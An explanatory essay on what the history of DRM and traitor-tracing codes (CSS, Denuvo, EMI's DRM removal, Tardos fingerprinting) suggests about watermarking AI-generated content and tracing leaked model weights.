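# What copy-protection history predicts about tracing AI outputs and leaked model weights

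## What tracing is meant to achieve

Tracing a file, text or program means working out where it came from after it has left its source. Film studios, broadcasters and record labels have tried for decades to trace pirated copies back to whoever leaked them. Governments and AI companies now want similar tools for AI outputs and for the AI systems themselves. The European Union already requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announces a voluntary code that sets out how to do this.

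Policymakers want tracing to answer four questions: whether AI made a piece of content, which model made it, which user asked for it, and who leaked a particular copy of a model. People often discuss these questions together because a hidden mark can help answer any of them, but a mark that answers one may not help answer another.

### What each question needs

A *watermark* is a signal hidden in content, and a *detector* is a program, usually holding a secret key, that tests for it. The simplest watermark carries no message, so the detector returns only true or false. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of watermarking for AI, calls this a zero-bit watermark. It is enough to learn whether one company's AI probably had a part in a text, but it cannot rule out other companies' AIs, because each company has its own key. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says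 that the company's key for its model Claude cannot identify another AI's writing or confirm that a human wrote something. To check whether *any* AI made a text, someone has to run every company's detector, and even then they would miss the output of unmarked models.

Identifying which model produced an output requires either a separate watermark key for each model or a message embedded in the watermark. A k-bit message can distinguish 2^k sources, so ten bits would cover about a thousand models. Files such as images can also carry *signed metadata*, a cryptographically signed note attached to the file that records its origin. The main standard is C2PA, named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The note can name the tool that made the file, but it is easily lost or removed, and a file that has lost its note looks the same as one that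 never had one.

Identifying individual users takes more bits. A mark needs about 30 bits to distinguish a billion people, plus spare bits to repair any damage. Zhao and colleagues point out that text has less room for hidden messages than pictures or sound, because fewer of its details can be varied. The alternative is to use *provider records*, which are the account, payment and usage logs kept by the company that runs the service. If the logs include the outputs, the company can search them for the passage and find the account. Claude's watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation, so only provider records could identify a Claude user.

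A model's *weights* are the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone who has them can run it. To trace a leaked model, the company has to put a different mark in each copy it hands out, because a mark that appears in every copy's output doesn't help find the leaker. The message in each mark can be short, since five bits distinguish 32 recipients, but each recipient has the whole model and can alter it. Even an intact mark identifies only the copy and the party the company issued it to. If thieves took the copy from that party's servers, the trace leads to the victim of the theft. An *open-weight model* has no leaker to find, because anyone may download its weights.

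### Three things called a fingerprint

"Fingerprint" has three meanings in this literature, different enough to cause confusion. In older work on copy protection, it means a hidden serial number. *Copyright and DRM* (Anderson, 2020), a chapter of a security-engineering textbook, gives the example of songs from Apple's iTunes store, which contained a mark identifying the buyer so that a copyright owner could sue if the song turned up on a file-sharing network. A plainer name for this is a *copy-specific mark*, a watermark that differs from copy to copy so that a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient.

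The EU code uses "fingerprinting" in a different sense. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), it means reducing a piece of content to a short digital descriptor and later comparing suspect content with the stored descriptors. This adds nothing to the file. YouTube's Content ID works the same way, checking uploads against a database of copyrighted works. Fingerprinting needs such a database, and IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, notes that the method is optional under the code. It is also less robust to damage than watermarking. In experiments in the thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), watermarking recovered about eight times as many images as this kind of fingerprinting after the images were cropped to half their size.

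A *model fingerprint* is a pattern in a model's weights or answers that identifies the model or its ancestor. It is relevant to disputes over whether one company built its product on another's model, including by *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A fingerprint shared by every copy shows that a model descends from the original, but not which copy leaked.

### Locks and traces

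Most of the money and effort in copy protection went into locks. *Digital rights management*, or DRM, is technology that tries to control what a buyer can do with a digital copy, usually by encrypting it. In the basic design Anderson describes, the seller encrypts the film or song and separately sends a licence. The licence contains rules about what the customer may do and the decryption key, which is itself encrypted so that only that customer's player can recover it. The protection therefore depends on the player enforcing the rules, even though the player is in the customer's possession.

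Tracing is meant to identify the source of a copy after it has been made, not to prevent copying. It protects only through the consequences that follow, such as a lawsuit, a closed account, or a decision to send a partner no further copies. Those consequences can also threaten innocent people. Some in the music trade believed that marks identifying the buyer reduced sales because they put honest customers at legal risk, and Amazon sold its MP3s without them.

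The same technique can serve either purpose. The DVD industry designed a scheme in which a hidden watermark meant "never copy" and compliant recorders refused to record anything that carried it, which made the watermark part of a lock. Tracing applies to keys as well as content. *Traitor tracing* means finding which authorised holder supplied a leaked key or copy. The standard countermove is *collusion*, in which several holders combine their copies or keys to hide who leaked. *Revocation* makes a leaked key useless for content issued afterwards, so a successful trace can be used to strengthen the lock.

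### How a trace goes wrong

A *false accusation* is a trace or detector pointing to the wrong person, model or text. Zhao and colleagues give the statistical part of this an exact form. A detector has a false positive rate of at most ε if, for any fixed content x,

Pr[Detect(x) = true] ≤ ε,

where the probability comes from the random choice of the secret key. The phrase "any fixed content" does a lot of work. An error rate measured on a sample of essays may hold for those essays and fail badly for another kind of writer, whereas a bound that holds for every x cannot pick on anyone's style. Tools that guess from style alone have no such guarantee, and their measured error rates typically do not fall below one in a thousand. On a platform checking ten million human-written posts a day, one in a thousand means ten thousand false alarms daily.

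A correct detection can still lead to a false accusation. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a text may carry the mark because Claude translated or summarised something a person wrote. In that case, a teacher would be wrong to conclude from the mark that the student did not do the work.

A *missed detection* is a marked item that the detector fails to recognise. Editing, compression and very short passages can all cause missed detections. When a prompt allows only one right answer, the output cannot carry a mark, because the model has no free choices in which to hide a signal. Designers can usually reduce missed detections by accepting more false alarms, and the right balance depends on how the trace will be used. Either error does little harm when a company is filtering AI text out of its training data, but if the company is naming a user to the police, a false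 alarm could implicate an innocent person.

A *forged mark* is a mark placed on content that its supposed source did not make. A low false positive rate does not protect against forgery, because it measures errors on innocent content, not on content made to trigger the detector. Durability makes forgery easier, since a detector that tolerates small edits will still find the mark after someone has changed a harmless output into a harmful one, which then appears to come from the model. Zhao and colleagues therefore separate a tolerant test for detecting AI content from a strict test, requiring an exact match, for attributing content to a model. The two tests can share one watermark. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) instead defines a single test that an adversary's text passes if and only if it is close to something the model produced. The "if" gives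 durability and the "only if" limits forgery, though a small edit that reverses the meaning of a sentence may still count as close.

### Who has compared AI marking with earlier security

Few writers who compare AI marking with older technology use copy protection as their main example. Gleichauf and Geer (2024), in *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models*, use cybersecurity in general. Both are fellows of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies. They argue that security engineers begin with a threat model, an explicit account of who the adversaries are and what they can do, and that nobody had written one for AI text. Engineers also want to avoid silent failures, in which a defence breaks without its owner finding out. But someone checking a watermark has to ask the company behind it, and cannot easily tell whether that company has been compromised.

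Their most interesting point is that a breach can spread further in watermarking than in ordinary public-key cryptography. Cryptographic keys form a hierarchy, so losing a lower key harms only what depends on it. A watermark, they argue, relies on a secret algorithm shared by everything the company has ever marked, so a single breach discredits all of it. They suggest running two algorithms so that one can replace the other, though this has drawbacks, and they urge lawmakers to avoid choices that are hard to reverse.

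The premise about secret algorithms looks too strong. Google has released a public implementation of SynthID, its text watermark. In schemes of this kind the secret is the key, which a company can replace far more easily than an algorithm. But a new key doesn't help with text already marked using the old one, so much of the worry about past marks remains.

*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) attributes the weakness of watermarking to institutions. It finds that policy documents assume that marks survive modification, that outsiders can check them independently, and that companies will cooperate voluntarily. The paper examines the first assumption with a small test of SynthID on an openly available Google model. The detector recognised four of five original outputs and none of the ten paraphrased or summarised versions. Five prompts are very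 few, and the originals scored between 0.505 and 0.527 against a threshold of 0.52, so the mark was barely detectable even before the text was changed. The test is therefore weak evidence about the mark as Google deploys it.

Their account of incentives is stronger. A company gains credit by announcing a watermark whether or not anyone can verify it. An open detector invites abuse, a restricted one is expensive to run, and a company that actually marks its output may lose customers to one that does not. They call the likely result symbolic compliance, and propose shared benchmarks, independent audits and penalties to remedy it. They do not discuss DRM, but its history has a close parallel. Film studios wanted DVD players to refuse discs sold for other regions, while customers wanted players that would play them. Anderson recalls that every manufacturer therefore wanted to have "the second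 most insecure player on the market".

The security engineer Muffett makes the direct comparison with DRM in *Digital Rights Management (DRM) doesn’t work*, which argues against a draft California law that would forbid large platforms to strip origin data from content. DRM, he argues, locked people out of their own property, burdened both lawful and unlawful use, and hampered open-source software. On his reading of the draft, apps would need secret keys to record permitted changes such as resizing, and would have to guard those keys from their own users, as DRM players did. He would prefer authentic material to carry proof of its origin, rather than have the law try to keep labels attached to fakes. He objects to making platforms preserve labels, so his argument mostly doesn't apply to voluntary labelling.

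Zhao and colleagues read the history more favourably. They follow watermarks from thirteenth-century papermaking through banknotes to digital media, and conclude that the technique has consistently preserved authenticity. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Anderson's account of the late 1990s, when researchers proposed marking schemes that others broke, often within a year. But banknotes are a success, as Anderson acknowledges.

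### Four conditions for the comparison

Whether a given episode from copy protection is a guide to AI depends on four conditions.

One factor is the number of people who hold copies, which determines how long a copy-specific mark must be and how many people might collude. A film on disc reached millions of buyers, and a single person who broke the copy protection could supply everyone else. When a studio sent a film to a few reviewers, it had far fewer suspects if the film leaked. AI covers the whole range, from weights that never leave one company's servers to weights that anyone can download, and its outputs may end up anywhere.

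Tracing schemes also differ in who holds the detector. Anderson judged that it was still difficult to design a mark that stays robust once the detection algorithm is known. Keeping the detector private keeps the algorithm secret, but everyone else must then trust the owner's answers. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) treats resistance to forgery, robustness and public detectability as properties that a watermark should have together. Ordinary digital signatures provide resistance to forgery and public detectability for files that nobody alters. Anthropic currently limits its text detector to approved organisations.

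It also matters whether a leak can be undone. A pay-television operator whose key leaked could issue new ones, which cut pirates off from the next broadcast because they needed continuing access. A film already on file-sharing networks stayed there. For AI, possible leaks include a watermark key, an account password and a full set of weights, and whether the leak can be undone has to be considered separately for each.

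The last condition is whether the provider keeps records. When music and film moved from discs to streaming, sellers could see what each account played, and subscription management replaced much of the work once done by locks and marks. A company that runs its model as an online service can keep similar logs. Zhao and colleagues list drawbacks of relying on them, including storage, the need for companies to coordinate, and the exposure of private conversations. They also note that a model's maker gets no logs when the model runs on someone else's computer.

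## Copy locks on discs, music and games, and what they achieved

Tracing is a fallback for when a lock fails, so it helps to know how well locks have worked. Hackers broke the locks on films, music and PC games, sometimes within days of release. Record labels then stopped locking the songs they sold as downloads, while film studios and many game publishers kept using locks, and both decisions made commercial sense.

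### Why the player has to hold the secret

Microsoft's Windows Media Player, an early DRM system, used the standard design of an encrypted file and a separate licence. According to Anderson's *Copyright and DRM*, every customer got the same encrypted song. The customer's player generated a public and a private key. The shop's server encrypted the licence with the public key, so only the private key inside that player could open it. This kept costs down because the shop had to personalise only the small licence, not the song.

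Encryption normally protects a message from outsiders while it travels between people who trust each other. In DRM, the customer is both the recipient and the person the seller wants to keep out. To play a song, the player has to decrypt it with a key, so the key and the decrypted song are both inside a machine that the customer owns and can examine. The seller can only try to hide them there.

Microsoft kept moving the hidden code to different parts of Windows through software updates. A 2001 theoretical result by Barak and colleagues suggests that no general method of scrambling programs can give strong and lasting protection. It is also hard to predict how long a particular program will resist attack. Anderson recalls that Intel once paid his Cambridge group to spend a fortnight attacking a prototype DVD player program. The group got about halfway, and Intel told its customers that Cambridge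 couldn't break it. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, later broke the code after working on it for a month.

### The DVD lock

Film studios worried about DVDs because digital copies, unlike copies of videotapes, do not get worse with each generation. In 1996 they adopted the Content Scramble System, or CSS, which the electronics companies Matsushita and Toshiba had developed, and began selling DVDs early the next year. CSS encrypted the film and stored some of the necessary keys in protected areas of the disc and others in licensed players. In a computer, the disc drive released the film only after checking that the player software was licensed. Someone who simply copied the files to a hard disk got a film that would not play.

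The designers had modest aims. Their specification, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted in *RealNetworks, Inc. v. DVD Copy Control Association, Inc.* (2009), described CSS as a way to stop "casual users" from copying. It also stated that the system's security depended on keeping its keys and algorithms secret. That was hard to do because CSS was licensed to hundreds of manufacturers and built into software on home computers.

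The secret lasted less than three years. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), the US District Court for the Southern District of New York found that Johansen, then fifteen, and two people he had met online took apart a licensed player in September 1999 and discovered the algorithm and keys. They used these to write DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. The keys were weak as well as badly hidden. The designers had limited them to 40 bits to comply with US export rules, and Anderson says flaws in the design reduced the effective length to 16 bits, or about 65,000 possibilities.

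Johansen testified that he wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, an open-source operating system. The judge noted that others had questioned this account and that DeCSS ran only on Windows. But the rules for DVD software required companies to hide how their players worked, which conflicted with open source, so Linux users had a reason other than piracy to break CSS. The studios sued people who published DeCSS, but by July 2000 one hacker magazine's website linked to nearly 500 sites that claimed to offer it.

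In 2007, eight years after DeCSS appeared, the studios still received about $12.5 billion from DVD sales and another $2 billion from rental outlets. Copying a film remained a nuisance for most of that time. When an expert working for the studios swapped two compressed films with a stranger in 2000, the exchange took about six hours.

Of the 300 top DVD titles released from 2005 to 2007, 55 carried an additional protection system, either RipGuard or ARccOS. Both systems put deliberate errors on the disc that slowed copying software, sometimes by hours, but could not stop it. The studios spent tens of millions of dollars on them over four years, so they evidently thought the delay was worth having. It is impossible to tell from sales figures whether they were right, because nobody knows what the studios would have earned with an unbroken lock or with none.

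### One unlocked copy supplies everyone

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), by Biddle, England and two fellow Microsoft engineers, argued that locks on mass-market goods were bound to leak. It used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. The paper assumed that some fraction of users will get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that people will copy works if they can and if they find them interesting, and that fast connections link those people. If all three assumptions hold, one person with the skill to break a lock can supply copies to everyone else.

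A simple calculation shows why the size of the audience matters so much. Suppose that each of n customers has the same small chance p of unlocking a film and sharing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy gets out is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each person who has the film has a one in 100,000 chance (p) of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 99.995% when a million people buy it and about 0.02% when only twenty have it.

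The engineers also distinguished between locks by how far a single break spreads. They called a system weak if knowing how to break one player was enough to break all the others, and gave CSS as their example. A better design confines the damage to one player, but someone can still use that player to release unlocked copies of every film it can play, so the design doesn't protect a film that many people want. *DarkNet* (2002), on the blog Freedom to Tinker, concluded that copy protection has to be perfect wherever file sharing is widespread.

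Biddle and colleagues argued that how well a copy lock works depends on how quickly copies spread. Even sophisticated DRM would be useless if copies could reach everyone instantly, but a weak lock would work well if people shared only within small, isolated groups, because each group would have to break it again. Real networks fall between these extremes. Biddle and colleagues called for measurements of how quickly copies spread but had none.

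They also pointed out that a lock can cost the seller customers. A locked song costs money and is less useful than a pirated copy, while a song without DRM is just as useful. They expected sellers to do better by competing with piracy on price and convenience than by adding security. Later events tested both this prediction and the value of delay.

### What a few weeks are worth to a game

Denuvo is a DRM product for PC games. Hackers often break it, but how long they take varies widely from game to game. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, used this variation to estimate what the protection is worth. He studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, an online games shop, between September 2014 and the end of 2022, and compared the revenue of games whose protection had failed with that of similar games whose protection still held. The journal *Entertainment Computing*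 scheduled the study for its first issue of 2025.

A publisher lost about 20% of its revenue if hackers broke the protection in the first week, but only about 5% if they needed more than six weeks, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. On those figures, a lock that fails after six weeks still prevents three quarters of the loss. Slashdot puts the average loss at 19%, while heise online's *Games* reports a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks. After twelve weeks, a break made almost no difference. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* adds that publishers who removed Denuvo themselves after that point also lost almost nothing.

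Comparing games in this way could mislead if hackers targeted the most promising ones first. Volckmann found that neither price nor user ratings predicted which games hackers broke quickly. That makes the comparison more believable, though hackers may have chosen games by something he could not measure.

The revenue figures are less certain because Volckmann did not have the publishers' sales data and estimated sales from user reviews and player counts. Many players dislike Denuvo and blame it for technical problems, but all 86 games started out with it, so the study cannot show how many customers stayed away because of it. The 20% is an estimate of what an early break costs a publisher that has already chosen DRM. Whether DRM is worth choosing also depends on the licence fee and on how many customers it puts off.

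Biddle and colleagues were right that the games would leak. But a publisher that earns most of a game's revenue in the first three months after release can still profit from a lock that it expects to be broken later.

### What happened when music dropped its locks

In April 2007 EMI, one of the four major record labels, removed DRM from its entire catalogue of downloads. The other three finished doing so in April 2009. *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (Zhang, 2014) used the two-year gap to measure how removing DRM affected sales, with monthly figures for 5,864 albums by 634 artists across all four labels.

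The method, known as difference-in-differences, compares the change in EMI's sales after April 2007 with the change at the other labels over the same period. In simplified form, the equation is

log(sales + 1) = α + β(EMI × after April 2007) + controls + error,

where the controls allow for lasting differences between albums, for market-wide changes from month to month, and for each album's sales in physical shops. The coefficient β captures the extra change at EMI. It came out at 0.099, which corresponds to a rise of about 10% in online sales. Barney Wragg, who ran EMI's digital business, remembered an increase of about the same size.

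The gain went to less popular music. Sales of albums that had sold fewer than 25,000 copies in their first three years rose by 30%. The later journal version of *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* reports a 40% increase for low sellers. Zhang thinks that people discovered unfamiliar artists when friends could share songs with them. Some EMI artists had older albums on other labels, which still had DRM, and the low-selling albums in that group also sold better after EMI removed DRM from its own music. The convenience of unlocked files doesn't easily explain that increase.

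The study found no clear effect for albums that had sold more than a million copies, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 32% to a rise of about 23%. Those albums made up 69% of all sales in the sample, while albums below 50,000 copies made up 2%. Because the regression counts each album equally, however many copies it sells, the 10% average is weak evidence of whether a label with many hits would earn more or less without DRM.

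The comparison has other weaknesses. Only one company made the change in 2007, so anything else that affected EMI's online sales at the time could distort the result. The other labels began selling some music without DRM on Amazon that autumn, which probably made the measured effect too small. Zhang had no data on piracy, so file sharing may have grown along with sales.

The music and game studies are compatible because the locks were used in different circumstances. Denuvo often protected the only existing version of a game. The labels locked downloads of songs that they also sold on unlocked CDs and that anyone could already find on file-sharing networks. Zhang measured what labels lose by restricting paying customers when free copies are already available. Volckmann came closer to measuring the benefit of keeping a work off the darknet in the first place.

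### Control over companies that make players

DRM also gave film studios power over electronics companies, and this power outlasted the encryption. Pirates could use DeCSS without anyone's permission, but a company that wanted to sell DVD players in shops needed CSS keys, which required a licence from the DVD Copy Control Association. Film companies held five of the twelve seats on the association's board. More than 300 companies signed the licence, though they could not negotiate its terms and received the technical specifications only after signing. It required them to enforce regional restrictions and barred digital outputs that customers could use for copying.

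On 30 September 2008, the software company RealNetworks began selling RealDVD, a $29.99 program that saved DVDs to a computer's hard disk. It encrypted the saved films much more strongly than CSS did and let a customer play them on at most five computers. Free tools that removed all protection had already been circulating for nine years. Even so, on 3 October the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered RealNetworks to stop selling the program.

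This control had gaps. Customers could often turn off regional restrictions, and in 2007 a California trial court refused to stop another company, Kaleidescape, from selling a system that stored DVDs on hard disks. The court held that specifications handed over after the contract was signed were not part of it. But companies with products and bank accounts were much easier to restrain than anonymous programmers, and the studios could decide what kinds of player were sold in shops.

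The same arrangement has since moved to web browsers, with Google as the licensor. Anderson writes that since 2017 a browser has needed Google's Widevine software to show films from services such as Netflix. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, gave in because it expected to lose most of its users otherwise. In 2020 Google stopped supplying Widevine to open-source browsers.

### Why music gave up and the others did not

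DRM gave control over music players to technology companies rather than the record labels. Songs bought from one company's shop usually would not play on another company's device, and Apple came to control more than 80% of online music sales. DRM also did little to stop piracy. Wragg told Zhang that it made music awkward to use and had never protected against flagrant piracy. In 2005 Sony had also tried to restrict copying from CDs with software that hid itself on customers' computers, and Microsoft classified the software as malware. EMI's rivals were angry when EMI dropped DRM, but two years later they agreed to let Apple sell their music without it.

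Film studios were in a stronger position. They had encrypted nearly all their DVDs from the start, so they had no equivalent of the unlocked CD, and they later encrypted Blu-ray discs with a newer system called AACS. They also sell the same film several times, first to cinemas, then to airlines and hotels, for home viewing, and finally to television. A lock that delays copying can protect the next sale even if someone breaks it later.

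Games are also technically easier to protect. A film has to be shown as pictures and sound, which someone can record, but a game is a program that can keep checking whether it is running on an approved machine. Console makers built their hardware to run only software they had approved, and they often sold the consoles cheaply and made their money on the games. Online games add further protection by keeping part of the program on the publisher's server. The publisher can give away the rest because a copy is of little use without the server.

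### What this means for model weights

Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to goods that thousands or millions of nearly anonymous people can buy, and explicitly excluded military and industrial secrets. Weights that never leave a company's servers are closer to those secrets. Few people hold them, so n is small and a leak is far from inevitable. But p may be much larger than for a film, because a valuable model could attract skilled and well-funded thieves.

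A company that lets customers run its model on their own machines faces the old DRM problem. It can encrypt the weights for delivery, but the customer's machine has to decrypt them to use them. Special hardware can make the key harder to extract, as it does in games consoles. The more reliable method is to keep the weights and sell access over the internet. Anderson predicted in 2008 that software delivered this way "may be the ultimate copyright protection", and much of the software industry has since adopted this method.

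A lock protects the weights only until the first unprotected copy gets out. Stronger encryption on the remaining copies doesn't affect the leaked one, and whoever has it can run the model without the company's server. A company that replaces its models every year may still value delaying a leak, as game publishers do, because it can earn most of a model's revenue before the leak happens. A delay is less useful to someone worried about dangerous uses, since the leaked model will still be as capable years later.

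## The mathematics of identifying who leaked a copy

Tracing a leak is easy if one person released a marked copy, but much harder if several people combined their copies first. Most of the theory of traitor tracing is about the second case. The main result is that a seller can identify at least one colluder with very little risk of accusing an innocent person, but the number of hidden marks needed grows with the square of the number of colluders.

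### Keys in a pirate decoder

*Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) proposed encryption schemes that help a seller find the source of a leak when many people have access to the same data. The journal version (Chor, Fiat and colleagues, 2000) uses pay television as its example. A television company encrypts its programmes and gives each customer a decoder containing keys. A dishonest customer, or traitor, can extract the keys and help build a *pirate decoder*, which decrypts the broadcasts for people who haven't paid. If every customer had the same keys, the company couldn't tell from a captured pirate decoder who had leaked them. Each customer therefore needs a different set, but broadcasting a separately encrypted programme for each of them would be impractical.

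The solution is to divide the key for a programme into many shares and send each share encrypted under several different keys. Every decoder holds one of those keys for each share, chosen at random, so all the decoders recover the same programme key using different sets of keys. Several traitors may mix keys from their decoders, hoping that the resulting set won't identify any of them.

Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, describe the simplest version. To catch up to c traitors, the company makes 4c keys for each share and uses

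m = (4/3) c log₂(1/e)

shares, where e is the chance it will accept of accusing any particular innocent customer. When it finds a pirate decoder, it accuses the customer whose keys match the most. This works because the decoder needs a key for every share. At least one of the c traitors must have supplied m/c of them or more, while an innocent customer matches only about m/(4c) by luck. With 1,000 customers, ten traitors and a 1% overall risk of a false accusation, e is 0.00001 and the company needs 222 shares. At least one traitor will match 23 keys or more, and the average innocent customer five or six.

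The company can't count on finding more than one traitor, because the group may have built the decoder entirely from one member's keys. The usual guarantee is therefore that tracing identifies at least one traitor and nobody innocent, except with some small probability.

Tracing keys also works only if the traitors share their keys, which differ between customers. They could instead decrypt a programme and share that. Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu point out in *Tracing and Revoking Pirate Rebroadcasts* that the shared programme then contains no information about whose keys decrypted it. To trace the programme, the company has to make the copies themselves differ.

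### The marking assumption

Suppose a distributor cuts a film into segments and makes two almost identical versions of each, called 0 and 1. Each copy contains its own sequence of versions, called its codeword, and the full list of codewords is called a code. If only one person leaks, a code for n copies needs only about log₂ n segments, according to *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2013), so ten segments are enough for 1,000 copies.

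Colluders can find marks by comparing their copies, and wherever two copies differ, they can choose either version. In the late 1990s Boneh and Shaw based their theory on the *marking assumption* that colluders can find and change only the positions where their copies differ. For example, if one copy has the codeword 0110 and another has 0011, the colluders can change the second and fourth positions, but their forged copy must still have a 0 in the first and a 1 in the third.

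Without this assumption, colluders could write any codeword, including an innocent person's. The positions they can't change limit what they can produce, which gives the distributor evidence about who took part.

Even so, the distributor can never be certain, because no code with two versions per segment can rule out errors, a result that Huang and Moulin (2010), in *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games*, credit to Boneh and Shaw. For any three copies, a fourth can be made that matches the majority in every segment. Any two of the three holders could have produced it, because at least one of them has the majority version of each segment. So whichever holder the distributor accuses, the other two could have made the copy without them.

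Distributors must therefore accept a small chance of error and keep part of the code's design secret. In Boneh and Shaw's basic code, which Blayer and Tassa describe, the distributor orders the holders and divides the positions into blocks. The first holder has 1s everywhere. The second has 0s in the first block and 1s after that, the third has 0s in the first two blocks, and so on. The distributor then secretly shuffles all the positions. Only the second holder's copy differs between the first block and the second, so nobody else can tell those two blocks apart. If the proportion of 1s in a leaked copy differs clearly between those blocks, the second holder almost certainly took part.

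This code becomes very long when there are many holders. Boneh and Shaw shortened it by combining it with the scheme of Chor and colleagues, but the combined code's length still grew with the fourth power of the number of colluders.

### Tardos's code

In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos found a code whose length is close to the square root of Boneh and Shaw's. For each position, the distributor secretly picks a probability p, usually close to 0 or 1. Each holder then gets a 1 at that position with probability p and a 0 otherwise. When a leaked copy turns up, the distributor looks at every position where it has a 1 and gives each holder

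+√((1 − p)/p) points for having a 1, or

−√(p/(1 − p)) points for having a 0.

The distributor accuses everyone whose total is above 20c ln(1/e). As before, c is the largest number of colluders the code is meant to handle, and e is the chance of accusing a given innocent holder. The number of positions needed is

m = 100 c² ln(1/e).

The scoring gives most weight to rare matches. If p is 0.01, having a 1 adds about 10 points and having a 0 subtracts about 0.1. An innocent holder's expected total is zero whatever the colluders do, because the colluders can't base their choices on marks they have never seen. The colluders' own totals tend to rise because they can't change a mark that is the same in all their copies. Choosing p close to 0 or 1 makes such shared marks common.

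The formula contains c² because this rise has to be distinguishable from chance. An innocent holder's score varies by roughly √m, while the average colluder's score rises in proportion to m/c. For the rise to stand out, m/c has to be several times √m, so m has to grow with c².

Blayer and Tassa describe the two guarantees that Tardos proved. The chance of accusing a given innocent holder is below e, however many people collude. If there are at most c colluders, the chance of missing all of them is below e^(c/4).

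### What the formula means for a film

With 1,000 copies and a 1% overall risk of a false accusation, dividing the risk among the copies gives e = 0.00001, and ln(1/e) is about 11.5. Tracing two colluders then requires 100 × 4 × 11.5, or about 4,600 positions, and tracing ten requires about 115,000. Tardos rounds the logarithm up to a whole number, which gives 4,800 and 120,000.

With ten colluders, the distributor accuses anyone who scores more than about 2,300 points. In Tardos's proof, the colluders' expected combined score is at least a quarter of the number of positions, or about 28,800 points. If ten people have that many points in total, at least one of them must have more than 2,300. A score of 2,300 is nearly seven standard deviations above the average for an innocent holder.

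Making ten times as many copies, or cutting the risk of a false accusation to a tenth, makes the code only 20% longer, but guarding against ten colluders instead of two makes it 25 times longer. A distributor therefore gains much more from choosing recipients who are unlikely to collude than from handing out fewer copies.

These lengths are a serious problem for video. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues report in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that a typical system can reliably recover about seven bits per minute. Finding a lone leaker among 1,000 people would take less than two minutes of film. With Tardos's original formula, finding two colluders would take 11 hours of film, and finding ten would take 274. A distributor can spread a code over many films, as the Blu-ray protection system AACS did, but then has to wait for the same people to leak repeatedly.

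### Shorter codes and their limit

Tardos's factor of 100 was much larger than necessary. A distributor can reduce it by accepting more missed leaks. Blayer and Tassa note that a distributor who catches no colluders in three out of four leaks will still catch a habitual pirate after four leaks on average. That reasoning applies better to films than to model weights, since someone who leaks a model may only need to do it once.

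Another improvement was to score positions where the leaked copy has a 0 as well as those where it has a 1. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) combined this with a tighter proof and reduced the factor to 23.79 for any group of two or more colluders. In the example above, the code shrinks to about 1,100 positions for two colluders and 27,400 for ten. For very large groups, the factor falls to about 4.93.

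Codes may work in practice even when they are shorter than the proofs require. In Blayer and Tassa's simulations, a factor below 8 was usually enough. If that holds for small groups, a two-hour film carrying seven bits per minute can hold a code long enough to guard against about three colluders.

Tardos proved that the length of any such code has to grow in proportion to c² ln(1/e), so later researchers could only reduce the constant factor. For large groups and two versions per segment, the lowest possible factor is 2, and *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing* (Laarhoven, 2014) gives a tracing method that reaches it. Making more versions of each segment can shorten the code, but Škorić and colleagues say that picture quality and the work of reading the marks usually limit video to 16 versions or fewer.

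### What the theorems do not guarantee

The theorems assume that the distributor can read the marks in the leaked copy. They don't show that the marks will survive compression or re-recording. In *Hybrid Traitor Tracing*, Jin and Lotspiech likewise take the different versions as given when assigning them to players, and they say that tracing copied films also requires good watermarks. Some codes tolerate a certain proportion of unreadable positions, but they must be longer.

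For model weights, code length is probably not the main difficulty. Suppose a company gives marked copies of a model to 32 partners and accepts a 1% overall risk of a false accusation. With Laarhoven and de Weger's factor of 23.79, guarding against two colluders takes about 770 positions, and a large model contains billions of numbers. But a partner who trains the model further can change numbers that are the same in every copy. The marking assumption rules out such changes, so the theorem would apply only if the marks survived that training.

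Even a correct trace leads only to the registered holder of a copy, who may not have leaked it. Laarhoven and de Weger define a "user" as one marked copy, so a person who obtains five copies counts as five colluders.

The distributor could also be lying, because in the basic schemes it knows every holder's marks and could make a copy that appears to come from any of them. *Traitor Tracing in Content Distribution* notes that settling a dispute then depends on whom the judge trusts. Cryptographers responded with asymmetric schemes, which are designed to give the distributor evidence it could not have made itself. *Communication optimal Tardos based asymmetric fingerprinting* builds one from Tardos's code. An AI company that accused a partner of leaking its model would face the same question of whether it had fabricated the evidence.

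Tracing may also leave most of the colluders unidentified. Laarhoven mentions a "scapegoat" strategy in which the colluders make sure that the distributor catches only one of them. The distributor has a good chance of finding everyone if they all contribute in the same way, but it can't force them to do so.

If more than c people collude, Tardos's code may fail to identify any of them, though innocent holders keep their protection. By contrast, Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu found that the code in AACS could lead to accusations against innocent users if too many people colluded. The 1% risk in the example applies to each leaked copy separately, so a distributor who traced a hundred leaks could expect to make up to one false accusation.

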